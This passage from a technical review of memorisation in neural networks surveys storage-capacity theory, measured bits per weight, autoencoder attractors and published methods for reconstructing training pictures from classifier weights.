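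The number of pairs the matrix can store therefore grows roughly as d², the number of weights it has. Nichani and colleagues prove this up to logarithmic factors, and they point out that one step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces the required matrix. They also trained such matrices and found that the largest number of pairs recalled with at least 99% accuracy grew as the theorem predicts.

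Hopfield's d/log d is lower than this d² partly because each lookup in a Hopfield network returns more information. A recalled pattern of 1,000 random signs contains 1,000 bits, whereas identifying one of 10,000 answers takes only about 13 bits.

The proof requires every key to have its own answer. If 10,000 keys instead share five answers, the overlaps of about 2,000 keys add to each wrong answer's score without being multiplied by the second small factor, and the noise rises from 0.1 to about 1.4. Cabannes and colleagues study matrices with few answers, whose capacity is only about d pairs. Nichani and colleagues avoid this limit by adding a hidden layer of m units, which approximates the power trick of dense memories. The capacity of the resulting network again grows in proportion to its number of weights.

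No method can do much better than this. A network that recalls N independent facts, each with M equally likely answers, must hold at least N log₂M bits in its weights. Some published constructions store N labels in about √N weights, but each weight then needs about √N bits of precision, as Nichani and colleagues note, so these constructions don't avoid the limit.

| Memory | What it returns | Items it can hold, ignoring constants | Main assumptions |
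|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield network | the whole pattern | d/log d | random, independent patterns |
| Dense memory with power p | the value itself | d^p | random keys, about d^p weights |
| Exponential memory | the whole pattern | exponential in d | random patterns, each kept separately |
| Matrix, few answers | the best-scoring answer | d | random codes |
| Matrix, one answer per key | the best-scoring answer | d², up to logarithms | random codes, arbitrary facts |
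| Hidden layer of m units | the best-scoring answer | m × d, up to logarithms | random codes, arbitrary facts |

### When some facts are more common than others

In real text a few items are very common and most are rare. Cabannes and colleagues model this with Zipf's law, under which the x-th most common input has probability proportional to 1/x^α. They then ask how strongly the matrix should store each pair.

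Storing every pair equally strongly works only if d is large enough to hold them all. Otherwise, crosstalk can corrupt the common pairs as well as the rare ones. Weighting each pair by its frequency avoids this problem but uses more capacity than necessary on the most common ones. For α = 2, the error then falls only as d^(−1/4), so ten times as many dimensions reduce it by a factor of 1.8. Storing only the d or so most common pairs, all equally strongly, makes the error fall as 1/d. Cabannes and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no other weighting does better with random codes.

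The best memory of this type leaves out most of the rare items, which fits poorly with the idea of a memory that holds every training example. Training by gradient descent does not separate common items from rare ones as cleanly. In simulations with too few dimensions, Cabannes and colleagues found that a large learning rate stored new pairs quickly but tended to overwrite old ones. With a small learning rate, pairs were stored only after they had appeared often, so the rare ones were never stored.

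### Facts in a small transformer

Language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with small networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Nichani and colleagues show how a transformer with one layer of each can use these matrices to answer factual questions. Each artificial prompt contains a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", among irrelevant tokens. The model has to pick out those two tokens and return the answer.

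In their construction, attention filters out the irrelevant tokens, and either the attention layer or the MLP serves as the associative memory. They prove that the model can answer every question if the number of weights in either component grows in proportion to the number of facts, again up to logarithmic factors. When they trained transformers of many shapes on random facts, the largest number of facts a model could learn grew linearly with its total number of weights, and extra weights in one component could make up for fewer in the other. The proof assumes that the codes are random, that answers follow no pattern beyond belonging to the right relation, and that no two relations share an answer.

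A theorem about what weights can store does not guarantee that training finds those weights. For a simplified model with orthogonal codes, Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches zero loss, and that it does so in stages if there are many more subjects than relations. The model first learns which answers go with a relation, so that for "capital of France" it returns the capital of a random country, and it learns the individual facts later. A small transformer with random codes went through the same stages, so the same weights held a generalisation before they held the examples. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) extends the theory to gradient descent on a finite sample with overlapping codes, and reports that trained one-layer models reached the best possible capacity in some of the settings tested.

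### Crosstalk in trained weights

The weights of trained toy models show something like crosstalk. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal and explicitly preliminary note, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) returned to the small networks from *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained one to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, then multiplied its weights together to get the effective connection between every pair of features. The network only had to reproduce its input, so connections between different features served no purpose, but many were non-zero because the features had to share directions.

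Olah and colleagues call these connections interference weights. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the useful connections were strongly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a slightly more realistic model, the two kinds of weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights was not enough to remove the interference.

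They use "weight superposition" to mean that many connections between features share the same weights, not that many training examples do. They also doubt that such sharing always amounts to addition. If two features lie in opposite directions along one dimension and the network has to double both, a single weight of 2 is enough, whereas adding two separate doublings would give 4. This is consistent with Domingos's sum over training gradients, which describes how training produced the weights, but it suggests that the finished weights need not look like a sum of stored key–value pairs.

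### Measuring capacity in bits

The theorems leave out constant factors, so the actual capacity of a trained model has to be measured experimentally. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured it by training models on random sequences, which have no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so describing one takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Given a trained model, a standard compression method can describe the same sequence in −log₂p bits, where p is the probability that the model assigns to it. The number of bits saved measures how much information the model contains about that sequence.

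Morris and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture, from about 100,000 to 20 million weights, for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each. As the training set grew, the total saving rose and then levelled off at a level roughly proportional to the number of weights. This level averaged 3.51 bits per weight for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added only 9%. Individual models ranged from 2.9 to 4.2 bits per weight. They treat the results as lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the best weights.

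A model can be full in this sense while storing too little information about any single example to reconstruct it. One of their models had 6.86 million weights and a capacity of about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete sequences. If that capacity were divided equally among a million sequences, each would get about 25 of its 704 bits.

Their experiments on English web text support this. In some cases they could tell reliably from the loss whether a sequence had been in the training set, with a score of 0.97 where guessing would score 0.5, yet they could not get the model to complete any training sequence exactly from its opening tokens. So the weights can contain enough information to show that an example was in the training set without containing enough to reproduce it.

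Measuring memorisation of text is harder, because a model can also predict a sentence it has never seen. Morris and colleagues therefore counted only the saving beyond what a reference model, trained on much more text, could achieve. This total rose as the training set grew, then fell when the model started to do better on new text. The decline began roughly where the information in the data exceeded the model's capacity. They suggest that a model that cannot store each example separately has to share information between examples, which leads to generalisation. This explanation of the timing is plausible, but their experiments do not show which information the examples share.

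The remaining memorisation was uneven, and sequences with rare words were generally the most memorised. One model with 20 million weights, trained past its capacity, could reproduce a Japanese sequence in full from one token.

### Counting facts instead of tokens

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information language models store. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work, which depended on the employer. Each person's attributes contain 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. They wrote these facts into biographies with varied wording and trained language models on them. From each model's loss on the names and attributes, they calculated how many bits it must store to predict them that well.

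When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with 1 million to 500 million weights reached a peak capacity of about 2 bits per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, the peak was about 1 bit. Removing the MLP layers made little difference at 1,000 appearances but reduced capacity by more than a third at 100. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits had a negligible effect on capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight.

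Allen-Zhu and Li stress that this is not word-for-word memorisation. After further training on questions and answers about some of the people, a model could answer questions about the others. They contrast this with their earlier finding that a model trained on a single fixed biography per person could memorise the text but could barely answer questions about it. The two models may hold a similar number of bits, so we can infer little from a capacity figure about the form in which a model stores a fact or the cues that will retrieve it.

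### Why the figures differ

Morris and colleagues describe the earlier estimate of 2 bits as based on quantisation (rounding the weights). However, Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from models trained with 16-bit numbers and only rounded the weights afterwards, so rounding cannot explain why their estimate is lower.

A more likely reason is the amount of training. Morris and colleagues would have shown the 6.86-million-weight model each sequence more than 50,000 times at the point where it was just full, compared with 1,000 times in the biography experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li doubled their capacity figure by going from 100 appearances to 1,000, although they doubted that longer training would raise it further. Another possible reason is that every token of a random sequence counts towards capacity, whereas a biography model uses some of its weights for grammar and phrasing, which Allen-Zhu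 and Li deliberately left out of their count. Neither group tested these explanations.

More recent measurements have widened the range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the random-data approach with a different family of transformers and finds only about 0.78 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the main model stays unchanged, and reports 2.00 bits per adapter weight on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. That figure is a lower bound, partly because the method counts memorisation only when the model can describe a random sequence in fewer bits than the sequence contains. Because it was pretrained on ordinary language, a smaller Qwen model initially needed 1,068 bits to describe a 704-bit random sequence. Training an adapter on the largest training set reduced this to about 840 bits, even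 for sequences outside that set. The adapter had learned the general statistics of random tokens, but its measured memorisation was still zero because no sequence had fallen below 704 bits.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two original estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight and uses it as theoretical support for inferring the size of undisclosed models from the facts they can reproduce. The figure of 0.78 suggests that this range does not hold for all transformers. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold when seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the drop to twofold.

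*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) instead examines how wide a transformer must be to memorise N items perfectly, and finds that the required width grows only logarithmically with N over the range tested. If every item carries new information, this logarithmic growth cannot continue indefinitely at a fixed depth and vocabulary, because the number of bits to store grows in proportion to N.

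### How much of a training set fits

At 3.6 bits per weight, Llama 3 70B could hold roughly 254 billion bits, or 0.017 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. Suppose that an average token contains 2.5 bits that cannot be predicted from general knowledge of language, which is an assumption rather than a measurement. The model could then store about 100 billion tokens word for word, or 0.7% of its training text. Kimi K2, which has far fewer training tokens per weight, could store about 9% of its training text.

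Both figures are probably too high. They depend on the assumptions that the capacity of small models trained on random data carries over to models thousands of times larger, and that the larger models use all their weights for storage. Much web text also appears only a few times in training, far fewer than 1,000. The calculation shows that most of a language model's training text is very unlikely to be recoverable word for word.

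An image classifier can be overparameterised and still be too small to hold its training data. Zhang and colleagues' small Inception has 33 weights per training picture. At 32 bits each, these contain 1,056 bits, far more than the 3.3 bits needed to specify one of ten labels. But each cropped picture has 2,352 colour values of 8 bits, or 18,816 bits. Even if compression reduced the pictures to a fifth of that size, the weights could not contain exact copies of the whole training set. By contrast, the autoencoder that Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained on 500 pictures has roughly 20,000 weights per picture.

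### Networks that memorise in other ways

A network can also memorise facts without the superposed code that theory predicts. In one toy task, a small network has to classify whether a first name and a last name belong to the same person, using the names of eight famous athletes.

Interpretability researchers first wrote a solution by hand that recognises eight athletes' names with six hidden units. Each unit covers four athletes, so no unit identifies an athlete alone. A unit becomes active when it receives both a first name and a last name from its four athletes. Each athlete activates three units, and the network answers "famous" if more than 2.5 units are active. "Peyton Manning" activates three units, but "Peyton Ruth" activates two, because Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth share only two units.

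In a six-unit network trained on the same task, a couple of units worked this way, but others used a code based on cancellation. Suppose "Babe" has a score of +1 and "Ruth" −1, while "Peyton" has +2 and "Manning" −2. A correct pair adds up to zero, and a wrong one, such as "Peyton Ruth", does not. One unit detects positive totals, another detects negative ones, and either counts as evidence against fame.

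In principle, two such units are enough for any number of pairs, provided no name appears twice. But each new name adds its own weights, and the scores need more precision as the number of names grows. The total also does not identify which athlete the network has recognised, so later layers could not use it to look up, for example, the athlete's sport.

A harder test of how well we understand storage in trained networks is to write down weights as good as those found by training, without using gradient descent or any other general-purpose search. The network has one hidden layer and must store as many facts as possible, each linking a random pair of input tokens to a random label. If the hidden layer has more units than there are possible input tokens, it can store every possible fact by assigning a unit to each possible first token. The first token switches off all of these units except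 its own, and the second token sets that unit's activation to a number that stands for the label. Trained networks don't appear to use this method, and it can't be used when the hidden layer is smaller than the vocabulary.

For smaller hidden layers, one hand-written design gives each label a set of units that stay silent for all of that label's facts. It is the best of the designs that its inventors considered similar to what training might find. When 90% accuracy is enough, it stores about a tenth as many facts as trained networks do, and this number grows with size almost as fast as theirs. If every answer must be right, the gap is wider and grows with size. Keeping the hand-written input weights and training only the output weights reduces the gap to a factor of about 3.5.

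The associative-memory theorems predict that capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights, but they do not explain the missing factor of ten. The trained networks seem to mark a label with active units rather than silent ones, and their weights vary continuously instead of taking a few fixed values. How those weights separate so many facts is still unknown, even in a network with one hidden layer trained only on a random table.

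## Experiments that recover training examples from trained networks

Capacity figures put an upper limit on how many examples a network could store, but they don't establish whether anyone can recover them. For autoencoders, retrieval can be as simple as applying the network repeatedly to its own output, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did with damaged pictures. Whether this works depends on how the network behaves near its training examples.

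### Fixed points and attractors

A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. An autoencoder that fits its training set exactly has a fixed point at every training example. For example, an autoencoder for single numbers might return 2 for an input of 2. If its slope near 2 is 0.5, starting at 2.4 and repeatedly feeding the output back in gives 2.2, 2.1, 2.05 and so on towards 2, which makes 2 an attractor. If the slope is 1.5, the same process gives 2.6, then 2.9, and keeps moving away from 2. If the autoencoder returns every input unchanged (y = x), the slope is 1 and 2.4 stays at 2.4.

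For pictures, the slope becomes a table called the Jacobian, which records how fast each output number changes with each input number. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which the function stretches or shrinks small displacements in particular directions. A fixed point is an attractor if every eigenvalue there is below 1 in size, but not if any eigenvalue is above 1 in size. The starting points that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction.

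Fitting the training examples perfectly doesn't guarantee that they become attractors. Radhakrishnan and colleagues reason informally that if each eigenvalue independently had an even chance of being small enough, a fixed point in d dimensions would be an attractor with probability 1/2^d. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels has at least 4,096 eigenvalues, so the chance would be practically zero. The number shouldn't be taken literally, because the eigenvalues of a trained network are hardly independent. They also prove that a network with one hidden layer and any of several smooth activation functions can reproduce an example exactly without making it an attractor. So whether training produces attractors depends on which weights it selects.

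### An autoencoder that stored 500 photographs

The main experiment used the ten-layer autoencoder mentioned earlier, whose units computed cos x − x. Its 500 training pictures came from ImageNet-64, a version of ImageNet with the pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained the network until the loss was at most 10⁻⁸, because a picture is a fixed point only if the network reproduces it almost perfectly. They then computed the Jacobian's eigenvalues at each of the 500 pictures and found that all of them had magnitude below 1.

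They also damaged the training pictures with random noise or with squares of various sizes and colours, and ran the network repeatedly on the results. A picture counted as recovered if the final output differed from the original by less than 10⁻⁷. Even when half the picture was damaged, the network recovered the original significantly more often than chance.

A network might also repair a damaged photograph by using general knowledge of photographs, so searching for false attractors (attractors that are not training examples) is a better test of storage. Radhakrishnan and colleagues started the network from 40,000 ImageNet-64 pictures that it had not trained on and from 20,000 pictures of pure noise, and found no false attractors. If the network had only learned to repair photographs in general, it would have settled on something close to the unfamiliar picture at least some of the time.

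A search from 60,000 starting points cannot rule out false attractors with small basins in a space with thousands of dimensions. Other autoencoders in the same paper did have false attractors, including 11-hidden-layer networks trained on 100 black-and-white CIFAR-10 pictures.

The recovery rates for the 500 photographs were very similar to those of the one-nearest-neighbour rule. Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjecture that in high dimensions the basins divide the space roughly as that rule does. But in a two-dimensional example with six training points, the basins looked quite different from nearest-neighbour regions.

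### One pass or many

Another of their autoencoders stored 2,000 handwritten digits from MNIST as attractors. When they gave it 58,000 other digits, repeatedly feeding each output back in led to a training example. A single pass, which is how autoencoders are ordinarily used, may not reveal this. The average reconstruction error after one pass was only 0.0135, so the network seemed to have learned to copy digits in general.

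A small pull is enough to produce this combination. Suppose each pass moved a picture 5% of the remaining distance towards a training example. The first output would look like a faithful copy of the input, but after 100 passes only 0.6% of the original distance would remain. Recovering examples by repeated passes therefore shows that they are in the network, but is little evidence of how much they affect a single output.

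Whether this network generalises is also debatable. By the usual standard, an autoencoder should reproduce new inputs, and an attractor is a failure to do so. Radhakrishnan and colleagues object that the identity function meets this standard perfectly without any training. They suggest judging an autoencoder by whether it restores damaged training examples, but by that definition memorising and generalising are nearly the same.

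### How many examples become attractors

The 500-photograph result depended on favourable choices. In a broader comparison, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained autoencoders with 11 hidden layers of 256 units on 100 black-and-white CIFAR-10 pictures, varying the optimiser and the activation function. The table gives some of their counts.

| Optimiser | ReLU | SELU | cos x − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 28 | 10 | 5 |
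| Gradient descent with momentum | 14 | 10 | 2 |
| Adam | 38 | 30 | 100 |
| RMSprop | 97 | 100 | 100 |

*Training pictures stored as attractors, out of 100. SELU is a variant of ReLU that also responds to negative inputs.*

All of these networks fitted the training pictures closely, although the loss threshold here was 10⁻⁵ because plain gradient descent did not reach 10⁻⁸ within a million passes through the data. With the same architecture and the same pictures, the number of attractors ranged from 2 to 100. This clearly shows that a network can interpolate its training pictures without making them all recoverable as attractors. But a count of 2 doesn't prove that the other 98 pictures are lost.

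The count also depended on the initial weights. With Adam and SELU units, increasing the range of the random initial weights from ±0.01 to ±0.15 reduced the count from 78 to 13. Smaller initial weights generally gave higher counts, but for units computing cos x − x, the same increase in range raised the count from 26 to 100.

Increasing the network's size helped more consistently. When trained on 100 MNIST digits, networks with one hidden layer of up to 512 units stored none as attractors, while a network with 31 hidden layers of 512 units each stored 99. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Radhakrishnan and colleagues observed attractors in these networks too when each hidden unit could receive information from the entire picture, and one such network stored 100 pictures from a 32-by-32-pixel version of ImageNet.

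### Storing a film as a cycle

Radhakrishnan and colleagues then trained a network to return the next example in a sequence instead of the same one. The network had 16 layers of 1,024 units, and the sequence was 389 frames of the Disney cartoon *Steamboat Willie*, with the last frame leading back to the first. They recovered the whole sequence by starting from random noise and repeatedly feeding the network's output back in as its input.

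The film is a stable cycle, the equivalent of an attractor for sequences. Applying the network once for each item in the cycle should return every item to itself, and the cycle is stable if the eigenvalues of this combined function are below 1. For two ten-digit sequences, one counting up and the other down, the largest eigenvalues were 0.0034 and 0.0033, so one pass through either cycle removes nearly all of a small error.

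Storing images as a sequence took fewer weights than storing them separately. The 100 MNIST digits needed 31 hidden layers as individual attractors, but when they formed a single sequence, all of them could be recovered from a network with one hidden layer of 512 units. Ignoring biases, this reduced the number of weights from about 8.7 million to about 0.8 million.

A cycle has a less demanding stability condition, which may explain the saving. If one step multiplies an error by 1.2 and the next multiplies it by 0.5, the two together multiply it by 0.6, so the cycle is stable even though the first step enlarges the error. The theorem behind this argument describes a chain of separate networks, one for each step. In the experiments a single network had to perform every step, and the theorem doesn't cover crosstalk between the steps.

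The stored order is a relation between examples, but the network was trained directly on every link in it. To get from frame 1 to frame 100, the network has to run 99 times, looking up one link each time. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the weights also store the longer connection directly, so it supports associative lookup but neither supports nor refutes the strong relation claim.

### What has been proved for one example

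The paper's abstract claims a proof that autoencoders trained on a single example store it as an attractor. The theorem for one hidden layer is narrower than that. It assumes very small learning rates and a special starting point, in which the weights into and out of every hidden unit are multiples of the training example, with the same multiples for every unit. Training then changes only two numbers, u for the outgoing weights and v for the incoming ones. If φ is the activation function, the largest eigenvalue at the example is

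φ′(v) v / φ(v)

and all the others are zero. For two hidden units with the S-shaped sigmoid activation, starting from u = v = 1, training ends at u ≈ 0.697 and v ≈ 0.929, with an eigenvalue of about 0.263. Each pass then leaves roughly a quarter of any small error, and the example is an attractor.

The formula doesn't always give a value below 1. If φ(z) = z², it gives 2 whatever the width, so the example is never an attractor. The result therefore needs a suitable activation function and suitable starting weights, and these starting weights already contain the example. The theorem covers whether the example becomes stable, but doesn't cover how training would write it into random weights.

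For training on several examples, Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove only that a network with one hidden layer outputs combinations of those examples, provided its starting weights are built from them. They show by experiment, but do not prove, that many attractors appear when training starts from ordinary random weights.

### When several examples become attractors in very wide networks

In *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*, Jiang and Pehlevan (2020) studied networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units trained on several examples, in the limit of infinite width, where the tangent kernel stays fixed during training. They found that whether the examples can be recovered depends on the length of the inputs (the square root of the sum of their squared entries).

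When the input vectors are short, every sigmoid operates on the nearly straight part of its curve, and the whole network is close to a linear function plus a constant. Such a function cannot return only its training examples unchanged. If it returns (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged, it must do the same for (0.5, 0.5) and every other point on the line between them. The network therefore never corrects a displacement along that line, so the Jacobian has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 in that direction. With n examples, under some conditions on the data and starting weights, there are n − 1 such eigenvalues. In simulations with ten-dimensional inputs of length 1, Jiang and Pehlevan trained networks on 2, 5 and 8 points and found that 10%, 40% and 70% of the eigenvalues, respectively, were close to 1.

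Long inputs reach the flat parts of the sigmoid. Jiang and Pehlevan calculate that, if no two inputs point in the same or opposite directions, the largest eigenvalue then falls towards a limit of at most 1/2, so the examples become attractors. Simulations followed this prediction as the layers became wider. Longer inputs also gave larger basins of attraction, for both random data and rescaled MNIST digits.

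Multiplying every pixel by a constant can affect whether the training images are recoverable by applying the network repeatedly, even though it adds no information about them. In this limit, the network is a kernel machine whatever the scale of its inputs, so its output is a sum over training examples whether or not those examples are attractors.

Jiang and Pehlevan show that when a deep sigmoid network is trained on a single example, its Jacobian at that example stays near its small initial value. The network therefore learns a nearly constant function that returns the example for any nearby input. This explains why attractors can form in one idealised setting, but training on a single example is a poor guide to the general case.

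### From generators to classifiers

Autoencoders are convenient to study because they output pictures. Language models and image generators also output the kind of material they were trained on, so running them can be enough to reveal training examples. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier studies that recovered sensitive training text from language models by having them complete sentences. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) cites similar findings for diffusion models. Recovering some passages or pictures this way shows that the network stores those examples, but not that it stores the rest of the training set.

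Training examples are harder to recover from a classifier, because it turns a whole picture into a label. An older method, model inversion, searches for an input that gets the highest score for a class. Haim and colleagues found that, on small photographs and digits, it produced blurry pictures typical of the class. Their own method instead works backwards from the network's weights to the training examples.

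### The condition that links final weights to training data

The sum that Haim and colleagues rely on uses only the final weights, whereas Domingos's sum requires a record of the whole training run. It comes from a theorem about two-class classifiers trained by gradient flow on the standard logistic loss. The network must use ReLU units and be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a number a multiplies the output by a fixed power of a. This excludes networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, and networks with bias terms beyond the first layer.

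Let y(x) be the network's output on input x, and let sᵢ be the label of example i, either +1 or −1. The example is correctly classified if its score, sᵢ y(xᵢ), is positive. Once every score is positive, training can still reduce the loss by making the weights larger. An example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its score rises, so the examples with the lowest scores soon account for most of the gradient. An example with a score of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20.

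According to the theorem, the direction of the weights approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for a particular problem, namely finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1. Mathematicians call such a solution a KKT point, after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. After rescaling, it satisfies

w = Σᵢ λᵢ sᵢ ∇y(xᵢ)

where no coefficient λᵢ is negative, and λᵢ is zero unless example i has a score of exactly 1. The examples with that lowest score are said to lie on the margin. All the gradients are those of the finished network, which anyone who has the weights can compute for any proposed picture.

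In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the condition means that the weights into each hidden unit are a weighted sum of the margin examples that activate it. A thousand units therefore hold up to a thousand different mixtures of the same examples, whereas the linear model in the first section had only one. Having many mixtures gives a search some chance of separating the individual examples.

For homogeneous networks the condition also gives a formula for predictions. If multiplying the weights by a multiplies the output by a^h, then w·∇y(x) = h y(x), and substituting the sum for w gives

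y(x) = (1/h) Σᵢ λᵢ sᵢ ∇y(xᵢ)·∇y(x)

At such a point, the network is a kernel machine whose coefficients don't depend on the query, and only margin examples contribute terms. Formally, then, its ordinary predictions draw on the examples that this method tries to recover. But like Domingos's formula, this formula also holds for random labels, so we can't use it to determine whether a correct answer on a new picture comes from recall or from a general feature.

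### Reconstructing pictures from a classifier's weights

Haim and colleagues start with candidate pictures of random noise and adjust them, together with the coefficients, until the right-hand side of the condition is as close as possible to the actual weights. They use at least twice as many candidates as training examples, since surplus candidates can take a coefficient of zero. A mild penalty keeps pixel values within the valid range.

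They first tried this on 20 points on a circle with alternating labels and recovered all 20 with some noise, while model inversion recovered seven. They then trained two classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, on 500 pictures each. One told odd from even digits in MNIST, and the other told animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. Test accuracy was 88.0% and 77.6% respectively, so both networks had generalised from very little data. The search recovered dozens of training pictures from each network, slightly noisy but clearly recognisable as particular pictures. At most three or four of the 1,000 weight patterns in the first layer resembled a training picture on their own, so most of the recovered pictures were spread over the weights.

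This might be possible because there are more equations than unknowns. The condition supplies one equation per weight, or about 4.1 million for the CIFAR-10 network, and the 500 pictures contain about 1.5 million colour values. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) still gives this comparison as the theoretical basis for such methods.

Haim and colleagues trained their networks in an unusual way. They made a million passes through the data, used all 500 pictures at every step, and started the first layer from smaller weights than usual, which improved the results. They then ran the search 100 times with different settings, producing about 100,000 candidates per network, and identified the successes by comparing the candidates with the real training pictures. This is a fair way to show that the information is in the weights, but someone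 without the training set would still need a way to tell which candidates are genuine.

### Which pictures come back

Only pictures on the margin have non-zero coefficients, so the method should recover only those, and the good reconstructions did lie on the margin. Domingos's sum has a term for every example that affected training, but most of those examples may be missing from the sum in the KKT condition. Both sums can describe the same network because Domingos's covers the whole course of training, while the KKT sum describes only its end point. Haim and colleagues leave open whether a better method could recover examples away from the margin.

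Buzaglo and colleagues scored each reconstruction by its visual similarity to a training picture, with 1 meaning identical, and counted scores of at least 0.4 as good. They recovered 40 pictures (8%) from a two-class network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, and 101 (20%) from a ten-class network trained on the same number. They attribute the difference to the larger number of margin examples when there are more classes. The ten-class network's test accuracy was 32%, well above the 10% expected from guessing but poor for this dataset.

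Their first attempt at the ten-class case, which used a separate coefficient for every pair of a picture and a wrong class, failed completely. The search succeeded after they kept only the strongest competing class for each picture, which greatly reduced the number of unknowns. The network's weights held the pictures in both attempts, so a failed attack is weak evidence that nothing is stored.

Buzaglo and colleagues also extended the method to other losses, including those for predicting numbers, by using weight decay, a penalty on large weights. When training has settled, the gradient of the penalty cancels the gradient of the loss on the examples, so the weights are again a sum of the examples' gradients at the final network. In some settings, weight decay made more pictures recoverable and allowed reconstruction from a convolutional network, where the original method had struggled. Practitioners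 usually add weight decay to discourage overfitting, so one might have expected it to make fewer pictures recoverable.

### Where reconstruction stops working

More training data makes reconstruction harder, as Haim and colleagues found when they enlarged their training sets to as many as 1,000 pictures. Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues reported reconstructions from a network trained on 5,000 pictures in 100 classes in *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023), but called the evidence preliminary. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) studied reconstruction from networks that build on an already trained model.

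*ImpMIA* (2025) describes all of these attacks as limited to a few thousand examples and mostly to simple, fully connected networks. Its own aim is more modest. It guesses which pictures in a given pool were in the training set by ranking them on how well each fits the KKT condition, so it requires having the pictures already.

Related methods recover training examples from networks close to the fixed-kernel limit. One needs the weights from both the start and end of training, according to *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025), and few outsiders would have the starting weights.

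### Other training sets that fit the same weights

Counting equations works only if the equations contain enough independent information to determine the pictures. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that they often don't. Its proofs mainly concern networks with one hidden layer, and the mixtures described above help explain its two basic constructions.

If two margin examples have the same label and activate exactly the same hidden units, they appear together in every mixture. A single weighted average of the two can replace them without changing any of the network's weights. Similarly, one example can be split into two on either side of it, provided both keep its label and activate the same units.

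In many cases the split can be arbitrarily wide. Suppose the third number in every training example is zero. The weights into each hidden unit are sums of the examples, so their third entry is also zero, and no unit responds to that number. Replacing the example (1, 0, 0) with (1, 0, 100) and (1, 0, −100), each with half its coefficient, therefore still satisfies the condition exactly. The same argument applies whenever the training examples do not span the input space. Any 500 colour pictures of 3,072 numbers each fail to span it, because 500 vectors span at most 500 dimensions.

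The condition alone therefore cannot identify the training pictures in such cases, so the successful reconstructions must depend partly on prior knowledge. Haim and colleagues supplied this knowledge through the limits on pixel values and the scale of the random starting pictures, which exclude the distant alternatives.

Refael and colleagues tested how much the hint matters. They trained a network on 500 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, then started searches from spheres of different radii. All the searches satisfied the condition about equally well, ending with objective values between 330 and 332, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting radius moved away from the true one. The researchers also added a constant to all the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 training set without adjusting the search for it. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept only vague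 traces of a few training pictures and looked like averages of several, and with a shift of 5 they failed entirely.

The two groups disagree about the effect of longer training. Haim and colleagues found that it improved their reconstructions, which is expected if the network was approaching the KKT point. Refael and colleagues conclude that better-trained networks are less vulnerable, because the alternatives can lie further from the real data. Both could be right, since a search that starts from sensible pixel values may not end at a distant alternative even if one provably exists. Refael and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might work out the range of the data from the network itself, and a secret shift would then offer little protection. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) still describes the theory of these methods as incomplete.

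## Experiments that vary the amount of training data

Haim and colleagues found that training pictures became harder to reconstruct as the training set grew. This could mean that the networks stored less information about each picture, or only that the search for the pictures became harder. A better way to tell is to train the same kind of network on sets of many sizes and compare its internal codes and outputs.

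### When more data makes the test loss worse

More training data usually lowers the test loss, but over some range of sizes it can raise it. This is a form of double descent, and a linear model with 100 weights, trained on slightly noisy targets, shows how it can happen. With 20 examples, many settings of the weights fit perfectly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. With 100 examples, usually just one setting fits perfectly, and matching the noise can require very large weights, which give poor predictions on new inputs. With 1,000 examples, no setting fits perfectly, and the noise largely averages out.

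In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) examined the inside of a network during such a transition. They trained the small networks from *Toy Models of Superposition* on fixed sets of T examples instead of the unlimited fresh examples used originally.

Each input is a list of 10,000 numbers, which stand for features. A number is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1, so a typical input has about ten active features. Henighan and colleagues rescaled every input to length 1. The network squeezes the input x into two numbers, the hidden vector h, and then tries to reproduce x from them:

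h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

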